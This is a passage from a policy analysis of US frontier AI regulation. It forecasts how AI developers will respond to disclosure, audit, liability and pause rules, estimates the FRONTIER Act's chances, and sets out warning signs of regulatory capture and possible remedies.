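The side that loses in one venue usually takes the dispute to another. ML Strategies (2026), a Washington consulting firm, describes how the administration turned to executive action on preemption. But changing venues doesn't remove the original objection. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first supported the 2025 moratorium, then opposed it because it might weaken protections for children, creators and conservatives. She wanted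 Congress to pass federal protections before it blocked state laws. Later bills offered federal rules on catastrophic risk, only part of what she had asked for.

### Whether data centers predict anything about safety rules

There are good reasons to doubt that a company's conduct toward towns predicts its conduct toward legislators. Such a link would be useful because fights over data centers are far more common than fights over safety laws.

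A data center needs a particular site, and a county board can refuse to approve the project. A company can train a model in one state and serve it from another, so no town can block a model in the same way. But moving helps companies less against a law like the EU's AI Act, which applies based on where a company's customers are.

Local harms are also easier to see. Residents can hear a data center's generators and read their own power bills, so they can check many of its promises. Legislators depend on the companies they want to regulate for most evidence about severe AI risks, because it comes from tests that the developers run themselves. The Hugging Face hack was an exception, and it changed the debate quickly.

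Another difference is that Festus could accept $45 million in exchange for putting up with a data center, but no payment to a legislature would make up for a pandemic. Compromise over a safety rule therefore usually means weaker wording. And many of the companies that negotiate with towns, such as Chirisa and BorderPlex, don't develop frontier models.

Some methods are the same for data centers and safety regulation. Data center developers approach officials before the public knows about a project. Similarly, OpenAI worked through governors' offices, and Anthropic showed its draft bill privately to a few congressional offices. But most industries lobby this way, so we can infer little about AI companies in particular from the resemblance.

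Public anger over data centers probably carries over to safety rules better than company tactics do. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that data centers have become a proxy for worries about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. The backlash is also bipartisan. The Conference Board's *Rising AI Opposition* cites an estimate that at least 100 localities have paused data center development, and reports that the Republican governor of Texas ordered a moratorium on approvals and grid connections until the state completes an audit.

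But anger about electricity bills doesn't automatically produce safety laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The day before, the House had passed a bill to make data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need.

Opposition to data centers may indirectly affect how companies respond to safety rules. The morning after the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American data center capacity, according to Hashim. A company that needs data center permits has a reason to look responsible, and supporting a safety law is one way to do that. Apart from that, the data center cases deserve little weight in forecasts about safety rules.

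### What the 2024 and 2025 cases would have predicted

A pattern that fits past cases may fail on new ones. One check is to ask what someone who knew only the 2024 and 2025 cases would have expected in 2026. That person would have known that California and New York had both dropped audit requirements, that Congress had twice refused to preempt state laws, and that the crypto industry's super PAC had claimed credit for defeating Sherrod Brown in 2024.

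| Prediction for 2026 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois adopts disclosure and incident reporting like California's | it did | 1 |
| Illinois drops audits before the final vote | it kept them | 0 |
| OpenAI tries to soften the Illinois rules | it backed a shield, then endorsed audits | ½ |
| Trade groups oppose the Illinois bill and Anthropic endorses it | both did | 1 |
| Preemption returns to Congress in a new form | it did, in the June draft and the FRONTIER Act | 1 |
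| Congress passes no preemption | none by early December | 1 |
| Any federal duties offered in exchange are no stricter than the states' | several in the FRONTIER Act were stricter | 0 |
| AI super PACs mostly back candidates who are almost certain to win | they did | 1 |
| Fear of the super PACs makes candidates quieter about AI rules | many competed to look tougher | 0 |

The total is 5½ out of 9, which is mediocre, and some of those points were easy to earn because Congress fails to pass most bills.

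The 2024 and 2025 cases seem to predict how companies behave much better than whether they succeed, at least in a year when public opinion was turning against them. The pattern scores 3½ out of 4 on predictions about what companies, their allies and their super PACs would do, but only 2 out of 5 on predictions about what legislators and candidates would do. All three complete misses overestimated the industry's strength.

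Hindsight could have influenced which predictions went into the table, so forecasts published in advance are a fairer check. In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that preemption might soon return "in a new guise," which it did. That same month, *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) described the new super PACs as a way to elect allies who would block strict regulation. But the PACs mostly helped candidates who would have won anyway, and voters elected a Congress more favorable to regulation.

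In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected one more push for preemption early in 2026 and advised anyone who wanted an AI law to prepare for the period between the midterms and the next primaries. The push came, and the advice now looks good. The Illinois audits were harder to foresee, and OpenAI's support for them surprised even Nathan Calvin of Encode.

### Forecasts for six kinds of rule

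The forecasts below cover 2027 and five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A forecast counts only if a rule of that kind gets a hearing in Congress or passes one chamber of a state legislature. Each percentage is the author's judgment of the chance that the observation in the last column will not occur.

| Kind of rule | Likely first response | Likely fallback | Chance | What would prove the forecast wrong |
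|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | accept it | ask governments to accept one shared document | 90% | Anthropic, Google or OpenAI publicly opposes or sues over duties no stricter than California's |
| Incident reporting | support it but narrow what counts | longer deadlines and confidential reports | 75% | a bill on near misses advances and no developer or major trade group asks for a narrower definition |
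| Third-party audits | OpenAI and Anthropic support them, trade groups don't | limit what auditors judge and keep the right to choose them | 80% | OpenAI or Anthropic opposes an audit rule no stricter than Illinois's |
| Liability | oppose new grounds for lawsuits | offer compliance in exchange for protection | 85% | at least two of the five endorse strict liability |
| Power to block training or release | support it in principle and ask for a narrow trigger | time limits, court review and private evaluators | 75% | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all endorse a power to pause models with inadequate safeguards and none asks for a narrower test |
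| Waiting periods | some leaders support one that covers everyone, others resist | a shorter wait or exemptions for internal use | 70% | at least three of the five endorse a bill with a binding wait of 60 days or more |

The percentages add up to 4.75, so if they are about right, four or five of the six forecasts should hold. Three or more failures would suggest that the percentages were too high.

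The safest forecast is that developers will accept disclosure rules, because they already publish most of what the laws require and another state with the same rule adds little cost. They are more likely to argue about how specific a framework has to be. xAI seems the most likely to sue, since it went to court over Colorado's AI Act, but that law dealt with discrimination.

Incident reporting appears to take little work. If OpenAI had to report 80 losses of control, roughly the number in California's complaint, and each report took 40 hours, the total would be 3,200 hours, or less than two years of one employee's time. The larger burden is legal risk, because every report gives a regulator, and perhaps a plaintiff, a starting point for a case. Companies therefore seem likely to contest what counts as an incident. The best evidence against this forecast is OpenAI's own request to widen California's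 definition.

Companies used to fight audit requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed them and would be embarrassed to oppose the same requirement in another state, so the dispute should move to who hires the auditor and what the auditor may judge. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's leaked draft let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. How often audits happen also matters. The June draft of the Great American AI Act required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), while the FRONTIER Act required a compliance audit once a year. It isn't known whether any company asked for that change. If a government agency assigned the auditors and told them to decide whether a lab's safeguards were good enough, there is perhaps a 35% chance that both OpenAI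 and Anthropic would support the rule as written.

The forecast on liability is based mainly on the size of the possible loss, since a lawsuit over a disaster could cost a developer far more than any fine under the state laws. Hashim thinks the new Congress might consider strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. Anthropic opposed OpenAI's liability shield in Illinois, but Amodei has asked only that federal law leave existing liability alone. The White House might not help developers, because Sacks prefers product liability to government approval.

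A Senate bill will soon test how the labs respond to a government power to block models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would create this power, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. Opposing the power outright would look bad after the labs' calls for limits. But Anthropic's leaked draft and Altman's 2025 testimony against approval before release both suggest that the labs will want it to apply only under narrow conditions. Such conditions could still be good policy if they prevented arbitrary orders, so asking for them wouldn't prove bad faith.

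Waiting periods have the least precedent, so the forecast about them is the weakest. Meta hasn't joined the calls for limits, and xAI could change its position if it caught up with the leaders. Even companies that like the idea may not endorse a particular bill, because who benefits would depend on its exemptions.

### The FRONTIER Act in the 2027 Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the best bill to forecast in detail because its sponsors have published one version and described the next. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, calls the July version's safety and transparency requirements "table stakes." Her update would put independent evaluators inside the largest labs and require reports of near misses. It would also let the government order specific fixes or pause a model if a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risks adequately. Her November outline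 would leave stricter state laws in force.

The bill has to clear three hurdles by the end of 2027. The chances are again the author's judgment:

- The House passes it (75%). Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, and Trahan is one of their leading voices on AI. Her party also opposed the June draft within hours, so her name guarantees nothing.
- The Senate passes it, if the House does (55%). On Hashim's count the morning after the election, Democrats might end up with 56 seats, so they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes.
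- The president signs it, if the Senate passes it (65%). As Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out, Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, or about 29 and 11 Republicans on the same early count.

The evidence on the last estimate is mixed. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. But Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists spending negotiations among the Democrats' new powers, and the party might attach the bill to something Trump wants.

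Together these give a 27% chance of becoming law (0.75 × 0.55 × 0.65 ≈ 0.27). Hashim is more optimistic and expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. If each hurdle were 10 points easier, the chance would rise to about 41%, so modest changes in opinion make a large difference.

To illustrate the expected-cost rule with invented numbers, suppose the law would cost a developer 100 if it passed. The developer can spend 5 seeking weaker terms, which lowers the law's cost to 70 without changing its chance of passing. Or it can oppose the law outright, which costs 20, including the damage to its reputation, and cuts the chance of passing by a third.

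| Step and venue | Chance of becoming law | Do nothing | Seek weaker terms | Oppose outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the House vote | 27% | 27 | 24 | 38 |
| Before the Senate vote | 36% | 36 | 30 | 44 |
| On the president's desk | 65% | 65 | too late | 63 |
| Rules at the Commerce Department | already law | 100 | 75 | 87 |

In the last row, outright opposition means a lawsuit with a one-in-three chance of overturning the law. No row includes what the developer spent before making its choice.

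The model predicts that, in the House, developers will praise the bill and ask for changes, probably to the near-miss definition, the evaluators' access and the test for pausing an AI model. Trade groups are likely to be more hostile, because they haven't made the same public promises.

The Senate is the best place to turn the floor back into a ceiling. Sponsors will need Republican votes there, and the Senate's September draft combined stronger federal powers with an override of state laws. The bill's Republican supporters may also object to a floor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the July sponsors' aim of "uniform national standards," which a floor can't provide. Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not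 block state AI regulations*, 2026). It could therefore accept a ceiling if it considers the federal law rigorous enough. If the bill becomes law, the floor has perhaps a 60% chance of surviving. The chance of a law with a floor is therefore about 0.27 × 0.60, or 16%.

Once the bill reaches the president, seeking a veto beats doing nothing by only 2 points. A developer that had called for limits would probably lose more than that in reputation, so trade groups are the most likely to ask for a veto, as in New York. Companies save the most after the bill becomes law. Influencing the Commerce Department's rules saves 25, compared with 3 in the House, and fewer people will be watching. Companies could also ask a court to decide which state laws count as "more protective."

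If the bill stalls in the Senate, OpenAI will probably go back to promoting matching state laws. States would then have an opening to go further. Trahan writes that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act and that legislators in Massachusetts and other states are asking how far they can go. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws, which is roughly what a federal floor would produce.

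If Anthropic, Google or OpenAI campaigned to defeat the whole bill before the House voted, the numbers in the example would be badly wrong for that company. It might expect the law to cost much more than in the example, or think it could defeat the bill cheaply. If all three supported Trahan's update without asking for weaker terms, the rule itself would be leaving out a motive, such as fear of what a rival might release.

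### Why the forecasts could fail

Nine cases is a small sample, and the cases aren't independent. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 influenced SB 53, which became the model for the RAISE Act and then for much of the Illinois law. The same few companies appear in most of the cases, so the pattern may partly reflect the choices of a few executives and lobbyists, who could change their minds or leave their jobs.

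Most lobbying also happens in private. Without the leak to Politico, Anthropic's record would have looked stronger in October, and other companies may have circulated drafts that nobody leaked. The forecasts therefore depend on public positions. But a company can publicly support a bill and still weaken it in a private meeting, so a forecast could count as correct while missing the more important part of what the company did.

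Events can change incentives faster than a forecast can account for. In 2026, the Hugging Face hack changed what OpenAI asked of California, and Trahan replaced a ceiling with a floor soon after an election. A worse incident could make a strict law almost certain to pass, in which case the decision rule would predict less opposition to the bill itself and a harder fight over its details. A long quiet period or a recession could have the opposite effect. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms, and a company short of money may decide it can't afford to support even a 60-day wait.

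## Warning signs of capture and how to check for them

Predicting what companies will do doesn't show whether the public will be harmed. Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture requires evidence both that an industry changed a policy and that the public lost by the change. Evidence of the industry's role without evidence of harm shows only influence, while evidence of harm without evidence that the industry helped cause it shows only bad policy.

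Public evidence can usually show that a requirement was dropped, but not that a company caused it. For example, California dropped an audit requirement from its AI bill in 2025. Governor Newsom's own experts had already recommended outside checks, so critics didn't invent the benchmark afterward, and successive drafts show that the requirement was removed. But no published message or dated draft shows that a company asked for the deletion and got it. Chris Lehane's remark that OpenAI had shaped the law through the governor's office doesn't mention audits.

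That kind of proof is hard to get. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers agencies but not Congress, so early drafts of a bill usually become public only if someone leaks them.

### What experts feared in 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They asked which channels of industry influence mattered most, and these six came up most often.

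| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | steer which risks and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | lobby, hold private meetings and host dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | fund researchers or supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | withhold facts or release only favorable ones |
| Status | 7 | benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
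| Media capture | 7 | sponsor coverage and build ties with journalists |

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most didn't think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about the industry's influence.

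The sample was small and not random, and the counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. Some of the answers are also out of date. The experts said little about enforcement, probably because no government was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Now California's law is in force and the EU can fine developers. Only four experts considered donations an important channel, but two years later AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races. Another expert thought companies weren't seeking protection from competitors because they hadn't yet made AI a successful business. That explanation is less convincing now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

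The University of Edinburgh's more recent *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes how researchers read 100 news stories about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fit 27 known patterns of corporate capture, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The researchers say they can't show that these tactics caused citizens to lose influence. Their count includes attempts at influence whether or not they worked, so it can't show that any particular policy was captured.

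### Nine signs

Proof of capture may take years to emerge, but outsiders can check for warning signs now.

| Sign | What to measure | Where to look | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: ceiling preemption | state duties lost against federal duties gained | bill texts and histories | the federal rule is at least as strict |
| Text: duties that restate company practice | share of duties that companies didn't already meet | archived company safety documents | the law makes voluntary promises enforceable |
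| Text: repeated delay | number of postponements, and whether the reason for each still holds | successive drafts, standards bodies' schedules | the necessary tests don't exist yet |
| Enforcement: unfunded office | staff and budget per regulated developer | government budgets and annual reports | the office is new |
| Enforcement: auditors whom the company chooses and pays | how often critical auditors lose clients | published audit summaries | professional rules keep the auditors honest |
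| Enforcement: small penalties | fines against revenue and against the savings from breaking the rule | statutes, court records, company accounts | bad publicity or lawsuits deter companies anyway |
| Information: dependence on company data | share of an agency's evidence that outsiders produced or repeated | agency reports and public dockets | only the company can run the test |
| People: staff moving between labs and regulators | who moved, when, and what they had decided | ethics filings, lobbying registrations | few other people know the subject |
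| People: privileged access | each side's meetings and trips before a draft appeared | travel filings, official calendars, lobbying reports | officials needed technical facts and met critics too |

The last column matters most, because the signs probably also appear in many sound laws. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 100 laws are captured, and that a sign appears in 80% of the captured laws and 40% of the others. It would appear in 16 captured laws and 32 uncaptured ones, so a law with the sign would have a one in three chance of being captured. If checking the innocent explanation removed all but 8 of the 32 false alarms, the chance would rise to two in three.

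### What the text can show

Ceiling preemption is the easiest sign to spot, but it is also one of the easiest to misread, because a federal law that bars stricter state rules can still be stronger than the rules it replaces. The useful check is to compare the federal and state rules duty by duty, including duties that a state was about to adopt.

To find out whether a law only restates existing practice, a researcher could list its duties and check them against what each company had published before the bill appeared. For example, if there were five developers and eight duties, and the companies already met 36 of the 40 combinations, the law would change practice in at most four of them, or 10%. The law could still be worth having, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient.

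Legislatures often have a good excuse for delaying a requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal framework, points out that the framework's most important requirements, including third-party audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. A legislature that takes this problem seriously would set a date and pay someone to develop the methods. The excuse is much weaker if the legislature only postpones the requirements, or postpones them again once the methods exist.

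The FRONTIER Act allows a less visible form of delay. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one that can take the work. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a license, so the duty would never begin if the department never granted one.

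### What enforcement can show

An agency that lacks the staff to enforce a strict law can undermine it. The FRONTIER Act charges large developers fees that cover only the cost of running their registration. The department would need other money to license verifiers, read incident reports and decide whether a model needs an emergency order. Congress could provide that money, and the department's budget a year or two after the bill passes would show whether it had.

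The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same rules on auditor independence as Illinois does. But an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee can't depend on the result. Wei and colleagues add that auditors who attend the same events as AI companies may come to share their assumptions, as many in finance did before the 2008 crisis.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be somewhat harder to influence. They would need a license and would have to disclose their funding and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. But the company would still choose its verifier. If verifiers that found serious problems kept losing clients to ones that didn't, that would be a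 good reason to suspect companies were choosing verifiers for their leniency.

For penalties, a simple test is whether breaking the rule pays. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

fine > savings from breaking the rule ÷ chance of a penalty

If skipping some safety tests saves $15 million and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the fine has to exceed $30 million to remove the financial incentive. California and Illinois both cap the fine for a single violation far below that. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines would exceed $30 million after a month, and defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. Companies also care about their reputations, so a law with low fines may still work. Whether companies change what they do after a warning is a better measure of a law than the size of its fines.

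### Information, staff and access

Companies run most of the tests on their own models, so regulators depend on them for evidence. Companies may also come to dominate the public comments that federal agencies receive.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether the AI industry controls what regulators know through public comments. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone don't seem to give the industry that control.

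This is only partly reassuring. A company's unpublished test results may influence an agency more than 50 footnotes from a university, and a citation count would miss them. The study also didn't measure what the agencies did with the evidence. It cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The Yackees, by contrast, found that agencies moved toward what business wanted. Both findings could be true if businesses persuade agencies with something other than published research.

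The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed varied in how much they worried about staff moving between government and AI companies. One predicted that companies would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU AI Act. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Neither case shows that the move made a law worse, and the final AI Act still put duties on developers like Mistral. A stronger test would compare the decisions of officials who later joined a lab with those of colleagues who handled similar cases and stayed in government, but there are probably too few such officials so far for the comparison to mean much.

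Access is easier to document. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The group included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats who help lead their party's AI task force. Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, which would have blocked many state AI laws for three years. The nonprofit's parent organization praised the draft.

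The timing of the trip is weak evidence of capture, though it looks bad. Obernolte had been working on the bill for months, and 269 pages is too much to write in four days. The draft also required audits, which much of the industry had fought in Illinois, and the House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours. The trip would be stronger evidence if a version from early May had narrower preemption than the June one, or if the aides had refused to meet the bill's critics.

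Companies' access to officials also needs to be compared with a baseline. According to counts cited by Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered that year. One more meeting with a company is therefore unremarkable, but a month in which officials met only with companies would be worth asking about.

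### When safety technology helps companies avoid regulation

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) look for industry influence in the technology itself. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers could design software to make laws less burdensome. File-sharing networks, for example, made copyright harder to enforce.

Yew and Judge describe two ways AI companies can do this: avoiding existing laws and influencing future ones. A company can avoid a law by, for example, encrypting users' messages so that it can't read them and has nothing to hand over to a regulator. It can influence future laws by presenting safety tests, open-source releases and alignment techniques (methods of making models behave as intended) as reasons to rely on voluntary standards. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which the company said the science of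 AI evaluation was too young for very prescriptive laws. OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023.

The argument is useful because it draws attention to who decides what a safety test measures. But Yew and Judge deliberately set aside whether the technologies protect people. Encryption that shuts out a regulator also shuts out thieves, so nobody can establish capture without answering that question.

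Yew and Judge's evidence also fits an innocent explanation, since evaluation science was still young in 2024. If companies had been using that as a pretext, we would expect them to have kept opposing outside checks as the methods improved. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed audits in Illinois two years later. However, those audits mostly check whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself, so the companies kept much of the control that Yew and Judge worry about. Voluntary frameworks also gave three states a basis for legislation, so they helped bring about regulation more than they prevented it.

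### Testing three laws

The table applies the signs to the California and Illinois laws and to the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026.

| Sign | SB 53 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling preemption | over cities and counties | over local governments | over states |
| Restates company practice | mostly | partly, but audits are new | partly, but verifiers and emergency orders are new |
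| Repeated delay | audits put off until 2030, then dropped | main deadline moved once, to 2028 | verifier duty waits for a license |
| Unfunded office | no dedicated fee | developers pay for administration | fees cover only registration |
| Company picks its auditor | no audit | yes | yes, but verifiers need a license |
| Small penalties | yes | yes | much larger |
| Depends on company data | heavily | less, since auditors see internal records | less, since verifiers judge the safeguards |
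| Staff movement | no known case that affected the text | no known case that affected the text | too early to tell |
| Privileged access | OpenAI worked through the governor's office | Anthropic sought amendments, as did others | aides' trip before the June draft |

Industry influence probably weakened SB 53, but capture isn't proven. Latham & Watkins note that a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, which is much less than having to submit to an audit. The main innocent explanation, which nobody has ruled out, is that Wiener needed Newsom's signature after one veto. Even if documents proved capture, it would be the weak kind, because Californians are still better off with the law than without it. A dated request from a company to delete the audit requirement, followed by its deletion, would make the case for capture much stronger.

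On present evidence, SB 315 isn't captured. It moved toward what California's experts had recommended, over the objections of most of the industry's trade groups. The law does stop Illinois cities from writing their own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but that probably reduces safety very little because few cities could supervise a frontier developer. The main test will start in 2028, with the first audits. If they find almost nothing while journalists or employees keep uncovering broken promises, the first thing to investigate would be how companies choose their auditors.

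The FRONTIER Act isn't law yet, so it can't be captured policy, and the industry doesn't appear to have dictated its text. Its ceiling is still the most serious warning sign in the table. If the floor in Trahan's November outline survives, it would remove the problem.

If some version of the bill passes, capture will be most likely in the Commerce Department's rules. Those rules will be easier to check than the state laws were, because the bill requires the department to publish drafts and take comments. Researchers could repeat the Yackees' analysis to see whose requests changed the final text.

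### Remedies

The best evidence is for changing who hires and pays the auditor. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues let some factories keep choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

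Illinois could try something similar, since large developers will have to pay the state fees from 2027. The comparison is imperfect because no instrument can measure the adequacy of AI safeguards the way one can measure smoke. The experiment also tested several changes at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. At first, there might also be only a handful of qualified auditors to choose from.

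Wei and colleagues consider hiring experts into government the most urgent remedy, along with independent funding for researchers and auditors. This should reduce dependence on company data, but the evidence for this is mostly expert opinion. The public-comment study gives some indirect support, since universities and civil society groups supply evidence when agencies ask for it.

Most experts in the 2024 interviews doubted that disclosure would do enough to limit industry influence. One thought making officials publish their meetings with lobbyists would help slightly. Even so, a public list of meetings, trips and dated drafts is worth having because it would supply the evidence of causation that accusations of capture usually lack. Waiting periods before officials can join a lab have a clearer drawback, because people who know AI well may refuse government jobs that limit what they can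 do next.

A different remedy is to write fewer laws about AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that rules for a particular technology tend to favor established companies and invite capture, and that courts can handle most new harms with general law on fraud, injury and contracts. California's lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports him because it relies on general laws where SB 53 seems to have fallen short. But the frontier safety laws exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, so they are poorly suited to protecting large ones. Lawsuits also mostly come after the harm, which may be too late for the worst AI risks.
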